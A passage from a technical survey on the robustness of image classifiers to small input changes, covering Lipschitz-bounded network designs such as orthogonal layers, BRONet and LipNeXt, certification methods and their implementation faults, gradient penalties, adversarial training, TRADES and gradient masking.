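Separating the causes would mean varying depth and training independently. Researchers could apply the same attacks to the same photographs before, during and after training, using networks of 2 to 64 layers with and without batch normalisation. At each stage, they would divide the local Lipschitz constant by the margin to remove the effect of score scale.

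Completely untrained networks would still be a poor baseline, because their random weights make their margins arbitrary. A better baseline would keep the hidden layers random and train only the last layer, so that the network's scores are meaningful. The comparison with fully trained networks could then use only photographs that both classify correctly.

If the architecture is the main cause, the quotient should rise with depth even when the hidden layers are random, and training them should change it little. If training is the main cause, the quotient should be low at every depth until the hidden layers are trained. Repeating the full training with some labels shuffled would show how much of any increase depends on the task.

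## Building a fixed bound into the network

For an ordinarily trained network, the usual upper bounds on L are so large that the certified radii are too small to be useful. The alternative is to choose a bound first, usually 1, and train only networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most that value. With a bound of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so certifying an image only requires computing its scores once.

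This makes certification very fast. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, using a precomputed bound on L. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes the majority vote, needed more than ten hours for the same images.

A bound of 1 is of little use if the network's true sensitivity is far below it. The product of layer norms usually overestimates L because successive layers stretch different directions. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. For a stack of orthogonal layers, the product of the norms is exact, and any remaining overestimate comes from the activation functions. Designers can impose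 exact or approximate orthogonality through the training loss, the formula for the weights or the optimiser.

### A penalty that pulls weights towards orthogonality

*Parseval Networks* (2017) added a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖².

Here the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that, with the right step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone replaces W with

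W · (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This is one step of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. It changes each singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2 and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. Repeating the step takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

Running the algorithm to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so in practice training includes only a few steps. The classification loss also moves the weights away from orthogonality, so the final matrices are only nearly orthogonal. If each of 50 layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is about 2.7. The penalty therefore lowers the sensitivity but does not hold L at a fixed value, and a valid certificate still requires bounding the layer norms after training.

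### Formulas that turn free parameters into bounded weights

A layer can guarantee the bound throughout training by computing its weight matrix with a formula whose output always has a spectral norm of at most 1. The optimiser adjusts the formula's input parameters, which are unconstrained. After training, the matrix can be computed once and stored.

The simplest formula divides a matrix by its spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues introduced this method, called spectral normalisation, in 2018. It estimates the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and then by its transpose. For example, a layer that multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.5 has a spectral norm of 2. The layer stretches the starting vector (1, 1) by a factor of 1.46, which is the first estimate. Multiplying that vector by the matrix and its transpose turns it almost entirely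 towards the first input, and the next estimate is 1.996. The weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous step's vector and usually needs only one or two repetitions.

Spectral normalisation makes the bound known but does not make it tight. In the two-layer example from the discussion of certified radii, the first layer multiplied the inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the last layer multiplied them by 0.5 and 2. After normalisation these factors are 1 and 0.25, then 0.25 and 1. The network now multiplies both positive inputs by 0.25, although the bound allows a factor of 1. Normalisation has only rescaled the scores, so although the margin at the input (3, 1) falls from 2 to 0.5, the certified radius is still 0.354, as the product of norms gave before.

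The Cayley transform produces matrices that are exactly orthogonal. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix V, which is one that changes sign when transposed. Subtracting the transpose of any square matrix from the matrix itself produces such a V. The formula, which Trockman and Kolter brought to these networks in 2021, is

Q = (I − V)(I + V)⁻¹.

The smallest interesting case has two inputs:

- V has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).
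- I − V has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).
- I + V has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (½, −½) and (½, ½).
- Their product Q has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

Q sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so it is a rotation by 90 degrees. If the off-diagonal entries are t and −t instead of 1 and −1, the angle is twice the arctangent of t. The optimiser can therefore change the angle smoothly by adjusting t alone, and every value of t gives an orthogonal matrix.

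This holds in general because transposing V changes its sign, so the transpose of I + V is I − V. QᵀQ therefore equals (I − V)⁻¹(I + V)(I − V)(I + V)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute because both are built from I and V alone, so each factor cancels with its inverse, leaving I.

In the two-input case, the rotation angle approaches 180 degrees as t grows but never reaches it. More generally, Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

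Reversing directions is all that the layer in BRONet does. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built this network from matrices of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is now a tall, narrow matrix of free parameters. W reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. With the single column (1, 1), for example, it sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and keeps (1, −1) as it is. A narrow V means fewer parameters and a smaller matrix to invert, which saves time and memory. One such layer cannot represent a 90-degree rotation, but two reflections in a row can. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, deep networks of these layers were about as accurate as networks built from less restricted orthogonal layers, and often slightly more so.

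### An optimiser that stays on the set of orthogonal matrices

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, dispensed with the formula and let the optimiser work on the orthogonal matrices directly. These matrices form a curved surface in the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves it, just as a straight line from a point on a globe leaves the globe. Their optimiser first removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The rest corresponds to a skew-symmetric matrix A, and the update multiplies W by

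exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so W stays on the surface.

Computing the full exponential at every step would be too slow. Large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the exponential's series are enough. If the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues stop after A²/2. With two inputs and off-diagonal entries of ±a, the shortened series stretches lengths by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). At the limit of 0.05, lengths grow by about one part in five million. Such errors could accumulate over many steps, so once per pass through the training data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

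### Convolutions

Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. Bounding the kernel does not put the same bound on the convolution. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.6, 0.8) has Euclidean length 1, but convolving with it multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 and shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to 0.2 of its size.

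These two signals have the lowest and highest possible frequencies, and a convolution that wraps around at the edges acts on each frequency separately. The Fourier transform splits an image into its frequencies. When there are several channels, the convolution mixes them using one matrix per frequency. With suitable scaling, the transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1.

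A designer can therefore apply the Cayley transform or the BRONet formula to the matrix at each frequency, multiply the transformed input by the resulting matrix, and transform the product back. Every layer must then compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, using complex numbers, even when the network is only making predictions. Lai and colleagues also pad the image with zeros so that the wrap-around does not mix its opposite edges.

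Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign, which gave them a reason to abandon learned kernels.

LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. In each block, an orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at every pixel. The block then moves small groups of the mixed channels by one pixel, each group in a different direction, and leaves the other channels in place. Next, it applies the transpose of R, which would cancel R if there were no shift. The shift lets each block combine information from neighbouring pixels. Another orthogonal matrix and an activation function complete the block. LipNeXt has no attention layers because they lack a simple Lipschitz bound.

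### Activation functions that keep the slope

Using ReLU can keep a network from reaching the slope that the bound allows. The absolute value |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the last layer has weights 1 and 1, so each layer has a norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 leaves a network that computes only |x|/2. Its slope is half of what the bound allows because, at any nonzero input, one of the two neurons outputs zero and does not pass on its share of the change. In 2019 Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed that adding layers does not solve this problem as long as every layer's norm is at most 1.

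GroupSort is an activation function that divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. Away from ties, sorting only reorders the values, so a small change in them keeps its length. For example, to compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2. GroupSort puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines them into |x|. Both layers have norm 1, and the output still has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at x = 0.

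GroupSort with groups of two, usually called MaxMin or MinMax, has become a common choice. Leino and colleagues found that it gave their networks substantially higher certified accuracy than ReLU. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a chosen share of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. When the share is one half, this is equivalent to MaxMin with an orthogonal matrix applied before and after it.

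ReLU can also keep the full slope if the layer has a suitable residual connection. An ordinary residual layer computes x + F(x), and the only general bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus that of F. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

x − τWᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b),

which are 1-Lipschitz if τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖². With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 · ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The residual connection supplies the slope when ReLU is off, and the layer's slope is always 1 or −1. With two inputs a and b and the weights −1/√2 and 1/√2, the same formula outputs the larger input first and the smaller second, exactly as GroupSort does.

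### Which functions such networks can represent

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot represent a function steeper than 1. Whether it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function depends on its architecture. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions with one output can approximate all such functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs if it meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two inputs and any two values no further apart than the inputs, some member must take those values at those inputs.

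The proof uses the fact that, for any two inputs, some member of the family agrees with the target function f at both. It holds the first input fixed, chooses such members for finitely many second inputs, and takes their minimum. This minimum still agrees with f at the first input and is nowhere much larger than f. Repeating this for finitely many first inputs and taking the maximum of the results gives a function that is nowhere much larger or smaller than f. GroupSort networks with bounded weights meet both conditions, since sorting two values yields their maximum and minimum. Brau and colleagues caution that Anil and colleagues' result for these networks uses the maximum norm, and that extending it to the Euclidean norm is not straightforward.

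Murari and colleagues proved a Euclidean counterpart for their ReLU residual layers. With enough width and depth, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The theorem covers networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole but whose first linear layer can have any norm. In practice, engineers give that layer a norm of 1, and the theorem does not show that such networks can still approximate all of these functions. A second theorem shows that a modified architecture with explicit limits on every layer can. This architecture needs only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs, but there is no limit on how many layers it may need.

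Both theorems apply to networks with a single output, which is enough to distinguish two classes. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues could prove the approximation only for networks that may not be 1-Lipschitz.

Certification doesn't require universal approximation, since only the decisions around the data matter. Leino and colleagues proved that a global bound can, in principle, certify the same images as local bounds. Suppose a classifier certifies a finite set of images at radius ε using local Lipschitz constants. Any two of these images with different predicted classes must then be more than 2ε apart. We can place a boundary halfway between neighbouring images of different classes and let the score grow in proportion to the distance from it. This function is equally steep everywhere, so its global constant certifies the same images at the same radius. The theorem proves that the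 function exists, but not that a network of practical size can learn it.

### Training for larger margins

Fixing L at 1 makes the certificates valid but not necessarily large. A 1-Lipschitz network can classify every training image correctly with margins of 0.001, which gives certified radii below 0.001. Training therefore also has to enlarge the margins. An ordinary network could do this by scaling up all its scores, which leaves the radii unchanged. The fixed bound prevents this, so any increase in margin also increases the certified radius.

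To certify an image at radius ε, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 · ε in favour of the correct class. The hinge loss trains for this margin directly. It equals the amount by which the margin falls short, or zero if the margin is large enough. For a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, the required margin is about 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.15 contributes a loss of about 0.05, and one with a margin of 0.5 contributes nothing. Other designers subtract the required margin from the correct class's score and then apply cross-entropy, which gives a smoother loss with the same aim.

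Leino and colleagues built the requirement into the classifier's output. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have an extra class that means "not certified". Let j be the winning class, y_i the score of class i, and K_i an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score alone. The extra class receives the score

max over i ≠ j of [y_i + (K_i + K_j) · ε].

This is the highest score any other class could reach, relative to class j, if the input moved by ε. If class j still scores higher, no change of that size can alter the prediction.

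In the two-layer example, the input (3, 1) gives scores of 3 and 1, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1. For ε = 0.5, the extra class scores 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is below class one's score of 3, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 1.2, the extra class scores 3.4 and the network abstains, even though the nearest boundary point is 1.414 away. A tighter version of the rule replaces K_i + K_j with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, which is √2 here. This lowers the extra class's score to 2.7, so the prediction is certified.

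During training, no image has the label "not certified", so the usual cross-entropy loss penalises both wrong answers and uncertified ones. The loss depends on the bounds K_i, which are computed from the layer norms, so training reduces these bounds along with the errors. GloRo Nets do not need orthogonal layers for this. On CIFAR-10, the product-based upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a trained GloRo Net was 15.8, and a lower bound was 11.0. The product of norms can therefore be quite a tight bound if the training loss penalises large values of it.

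The network classified 77.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It certified 58.4% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier deterministic method in the paper's comparison. Under attack at the same radius, it still classified 69.2% correctly, so 10.8% of the test images withstood the attack but were not certified.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin, because raising the score in one region limits the values it can take nearby. Lai and colleagues therefore designed a loss that fades out for images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's limited slope for the others. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.284 with this loss and 0.258 with cross-entropy. An earlier loss that rewarded large margins without limit reached 0.275, but its radii were more uneven.

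### Certified accuracy on photographs

The table gives CIFAR-10 results as percentages of test images. AOL is a 2022 network whose layers are almost orthogonal. "Extra images" are synthetic pictures from a diffusion model, added to the training set because they raise certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
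|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Of the two networks trained with extra images, LipNeXt is 5.5 percentage points higher in ordinary accuracy but only 1.3 points higher in certified accuracy at the largest radius. AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy, but among the networks trained without extra images, it certifies the most images at a radius of 108/255. Progress since 2022 has been much greater at small radii than at large ones.

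This approach was long weakest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, and compared the radius-1 network with LiResNet, an earlier network from the same research group.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Extra images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
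| BRONet | 86 | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2,000 | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 | No | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2,000 | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when neither uses extra images. The lead shrinks to half a point when BRONet uses them, even though LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by 8.2 points, but these networks also differ greatly in size. The comparisons show that 1-Lipschitz networks can keep improving as they grow to billions of parameters, but not how much of the improvement comes from LipNeXt's new design.

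To a person, changes of these sizes would look small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or 1,296 values by one step each. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it would alter each value by 0.65 of a step. The largest radius in the table, 108/255, would alter each by just under two steps. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 is about 0.66 of a step per value, and 36/255 is less than a tenth of a step.

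Ordinary networks fail even at these distances. In Leino and colleagues' tests, attacks of length 36/255 reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from 85.7% to 31.9%. The certificates therefore rule out real attacks, but they don't cover changes that people would notice and still consider harmless, such as a slightly brighter picture.

### When a certificate is wrong

A certificate is reliable only if the program computes L correctly. The power method underestimates a spectral norm when it stops early, so Leino and colleagues specified that it must run to convergence before anyone certifies an image. They used only a few iterations per step during training, because an error there does little harm.

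Their program contained errors that this precaution does not remove, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the function essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, the GloRo program reported the false certified accuracy of 98.42% mentioned earlier, at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. (Brau and colleagues' account of the audit mistakenly puts this share above 98.42%.) For comparison, a properly trained GloRo Net reached a certified accuracy of 62.8% at the same radius.

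The error came from a safeguard against division by zero. The power method rescales its vector to length 1 at every repetition, and the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing by it. With very small weights, the length is below 10⁻⁹, so the added number dominates and the vector shrinks each time. In a test layer with the single weight 0.00001, the program's estimate of the norm was almost 6% too low. Anyone could exploit this by publishing a fragile network with suitably rescaled weights and advertising it as certified.

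Tobler and colleagues found two more faults. When all the scores were equal, the program certified the prediction at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. When the weights were extremely small, the program rounded L to zero and again certified everything. None of these faults affects the theorem behind the certificate.

Gram iteration is the safer alternative to the power method. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the repeated squaring. For the layer that multiplies its inputs by 2 and 0.5, the estimate is 2.06 with no replacements, 2.002 after one, and 2.000004 after two. All three estimates are above the true norm of 2.

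Tobler and colleagues combined Gram iteration with exact fractions in place of rounded numbers, and used the verification language Dafny to prove that their program never certifies a prediction wrongly. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts. Certified accuracy was only slightly lower than with the original program. On a GloRo-trained MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the new program certified 95.74% of predictions at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks showed that no valid method could certify more than about 97.5%.

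Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but it is done only once per network. Each prediction then takes about eight milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. It also assumes that the network itself uses exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round at every step.

Orthogonal layers can also be unsound when the program only approximates their formula. One widely used convolution, SOC, cuts off the series for the matrix exponential, so the layer's norm can exceed 1. Another, LOT, needs a matrix square root, and Lai and colleagues found that its approximation broke down for some starting weights even with 64-bit numbers. The BRONet formula avoids such approximations, apart from rounding.

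LipNeXt is more exposed to numerical error because it shortens the exponential and trains in bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its bound holds therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. One remedy would be to compute an upper bound on the norm of each trained matrix and use the product of these bounds instead of assuming 1. LipNeXt's standard version has 32 blocks with three matrix multiplications each. If every matrix had a norm of 1.001, the product would be about 1.10, and all certified radii would shrink by about 9%.

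## Penalising sensitivity around the training data

A 1-Lipschitz network must satisfy its bound everywhere, including in the large parts of the input space that contain no photographs. The alternative is to keep the architecture unchanged and add a term to the training loss that grows with the network's sensitivity at the training examples. The network's output can then still change steeply between the classes, where few inputs lie.

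In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) argued that a local bound suits classification better than a global one. An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. Its global Lipschitz constant would depend only on the transitions, while its local constant around a typical image would be close to zero. In their networks with one hidden layer, the certified radii from a global bound were on average 13% to 69% as large as those from local bounds.

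Part of that gap comes from looseness in their global bound, which was a product of layer norms. Leino and colleagues later proved that a function with the same slope everywhere could certify the same images. A robust classifier therefore doesn't need sharp transitions, though one that has them may be easier to learn. A penalty has the disadvantage of providing no certificate, because it lowers sensitivity at the training examples without limiting it anywhere else.

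### Noise and double backpropagation

The simplest way to penalise sensitivity is to add random noise to the training inputs. For example, suppose a model with inputs a and b outputs 3a − b and is trained with squared error. Independent noise u and v, each with mean zero and variance s², changes the output by 3u − v, which has mean zero and mean square 9s² + s² = 10s². The noise therefore raises the expected squared error by 10s², where 10 is the squared length of the output's gradient, (3, −1). In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that, near the minimum of the squared error, training a neural network on inputs with small noise is essentially the same as adding s² times the squared length of this gradient to the loss.

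Training with random noise weakly penalises the model's average sensitivity. If the model fits a 784-pixel image exactly, random noise raises the squared error on average by only 1/784 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient.

In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun penalised the derivative itself, hoping to improve accuracy on new data. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives their objective for a classifier as

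cross-entropy + λ · ‖gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient, and another computes how each weight affects it, which is why Drucker and LeCun called the method double backpropagation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second differentiation by comparing the loss at an image with the loss a short step away. With this shortcut, training a robust ImageNet network took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

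### Penalising the slopes of the scores

The loss gradient can be tiny even where the scores are steep. With two classes, it equals the probability of the wrong class times the gradient of the difference between the scores. If that probability is 0.0001, a penalty on the loss gradient has almost no effect on the slope of the scores. Penalising the Jacobian of the scores avoids this. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalising the derivatives of the scores worked somewhat better on MNIST than penalising those of the probabilities.

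In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalised the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian at each training input. This equals the sum of the Jacobian's squared singular values, so it measures average sensitivity and limits the worst case at that input. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. They instead estimated it by drawing a random direction of length 1 in the space of scores, differentiating the scores' component in that direction with respect to the input, and multiplying the squared length of the resulting gradient by the number of classes.

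Suppose there are two classes and the Jacobian has rows (3, −1) and (0, 1), so its squared entries sum to 11. The direction (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 10 = 20, and (0, 1) gives 2 × 1 = 2. Their average is 11, which is also the average over all directions. With ten classes, the standard deviation of a single estimate is at most about 120% of the true value, and averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12%. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST and up to twice as long on CIFAR-10.

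The penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. On CIFAR-10 the norm fell from 115 to 4.0 and accuracy from 76.8% to 75.4%. Shrinking the network's output scores also lowers the norm, so these figures alone do not show that the decision boundary moved. Hoffman and colleagues got better evidence from attacks, and could typically double the distance at which the attacks succeeded without losing much accuracy. On MNIST the penalty also did better than adversarial training, but the comparison was uneven because the adversarial training used one-step changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the test attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.125.

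Predicted labels depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same function to every score changes the Jacobian but not the labels. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore penalised only the gradients of these differences. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty is the squared length of the difference between two classes' score gradients, averaged over all pairs of classes and all training examples.

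On MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz regularisation increased both the certified radii and the distances to adversarial examples, with similar or better accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, and on German traffic signs, networks trained with dropout were clearly more accurate and about as hard to attack. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, attacks needed input changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but training was ten times slower and accuracy slightly lower. Hein and Andriushchenko could not certify that network because they had derived their local bound only for networks with one hidden layer.

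### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training searches for a change to each training example that raises the loss, then trains on the altered example. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several gradient steps and moves the input back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step goes too far. Each step needs another forward and backward pass, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training.

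For small changes, adversarial training is also a gradient penalty. If an attacker can change each input of the earlier linear score 3a − b by at most 0.1, lowering a can reduce the score by 0.3, and raising b can reduce it by another 0.1. The largest possible fall is therefore 0.4, which is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. If the change is instead limited to a Euclidean length of 0.1, the largest fall is 0.1 × √10, or about 0.316.

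The general rule uses a dual norm, which is the most that a linear function can change per unit of input change. For changes measured in the maximum norm, the dual norm of a gradient is the sum of its absolute entries. For Euclidean changes it is the ordinary length. A smooth loss is nearly linear over short distances, so the largest loss within distance ε of an input is approximately

loss at the input + ε · (dual norm of the loss gradient there).

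*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* derives this result and gives the weight as ε/2 when half of the training loss comes from unaltered examples. Double backpropagation is therefore closely related to training on Euclidean attacks, and training with the fast gradient sign method corresponds to penalising the sum of absolute derivatives.

The approximation gets worse as the changes grow. At a = b = 0.5 the score is 1, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.313. For changes of 0.1 per input, the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.108, but the true rise is 0.124. For changes of 0.01, the two agree to within about 2%. A deep network can curve far more than this loss does, and a search over the whole permitted distance can detect curvature that a derivative at the data point cannot.

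In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within the attack distance of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part. The first is the ordinary loss on the original example, and the second penalises the largest difference the search can find between the predictions for the original and altered examples.

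With several classes, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The penalty needs no labels, so training can include unlabelled images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TRADES kept about 57% accuracy under attack. In the same setting, the defences re-examined in an earlier survey kept at most about 47%.

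### Penalising Lyapunov exponents

The same idea applies to neural ODEs, which transform the input through a continuous flow and then classify it with a linear layer. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer used 4,000 points in a plane, arranged in two interleaved crescents, and a flow lasting 10 time units. One design used a single two-layer network to set the direction of movement throughout, while the other used five simpler networks in sequence, each for 2 time units.

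Their penalty is the average over the training points of

max(λ, 0.05),

where λ is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent from the start of the flow to a chosen time T₁. Exponents below 0.05 incur no extra penalty. With T₁ = 2, this allows a small difference to grow by about 11% before the penalty starts to rise.

Penalising the whole flow lowered the exponents but barely changed the predictions, because the final layer compensated by magnifying the smaller differences. Penalising only the early part, with T₁ = 2 in the first design and 6 in the second, had more effect. The ridge of high exponents in the middle of the plane disappeared or blurred, and the band of inputs with class probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 widened. The computation needed for the penalty grows with the square of T₁, so stopping at 2 instead of 10 reduces it by a factor of about 25.

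Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the penalty improves robustness, but their evidence is plots of the exponents and predictions. They report no accuracy under attack and leave images to future work. A wider band of uncertain predictions makes confident mistakes near the boundary less likely, but doesn't necessarily move the boundary farther from the data.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which leaves a function flat at the data points but steep nearby, can distort measurements and also make attacks fail. The gradient at the data points is too small to guide an attack that follows it, so the network seems more robust than it is.

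The slope of the loss at an input can greatly underestimate how much the loss rises nearby, as it did for the ResNet-56 whose margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. If the margin fell at a constant rate and only two classes mattered, its slope was about 146. But the rival class had a probability of only about 0.00004 at the original input, so the slope of the loss there was about 0.005. At that slope, moving 0.07 would raise the loss by about 0.0004, but the loss at the decision boundary is log 2, or about 0.69.

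Defensive distillation seemed to work for a related reason. It divides the network's scores by a large number, such as 100, during training, which encourages the network to produce very large scores. Without the division, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computed gradients are unreliable. Hoffman and colleagues found that such a network appeared robust when gradient attacks used the undivided scores, but was fragile when the attacks divided the scores by 100 again.

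Adversarial training can also produce masking if its search takes only one step. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an image transformer this way on ImageNet. After 57 passes through the data, it classified 52% of images correctly under the one-step attack, but only 9.8% under a 100-step attack. It had learned to defeat the attack used in training without becoming robust.

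Many published defences failed for similar reasons. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the defences presented at one conference and found that most relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that are missing, misleading or too small to use. They defeated these defences by building usable approximations of the gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports that a later examination of newer defences reached similar conclusions, and that multi-step adversarial training has consistently withstood attacks designed specifically against it.

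### Stronger attacks and curvature control

Researchers now test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design around how that defence works, and with standard collections of different attacks. AutoAttack, the most widely used collection, combines gradient attacks on several loss functions, a search for the nearest decision boundary, and an attack called Square that uses no gradients. Square can therefore find a nearby boundary even where gradients are small, although a failed attack does not prove that no boundary is nearby.

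A single attack can fail on images that a collection of attacks gets misclassified. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, a ten-step gradient attack left 0.25% correctly classified, while AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, left none. The loss gradients were about 100,000 times smaller on average at the images where the ten-step attack failed than at those where it succeeded.

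Another remedy is to keep the gradient from changing quickly around the data point. If the loss gradient has length g at an image and changes by at most c per unit of distance, a change of length ε raises the loss by at most

g · ε + c · ε²/2.

A gradient penalty reduces only g. A curvature penalty reduces c by penalising the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient a short step away. A local-linearity penalty compares the loss at nearby points with the values a straight line would give. One version picks two random points near the image and checks whether the loss between them equals the weighted average of their losses. A steep linear function passes this check perfectly, so in principle robustness requires a small gradient as well as low curvature.

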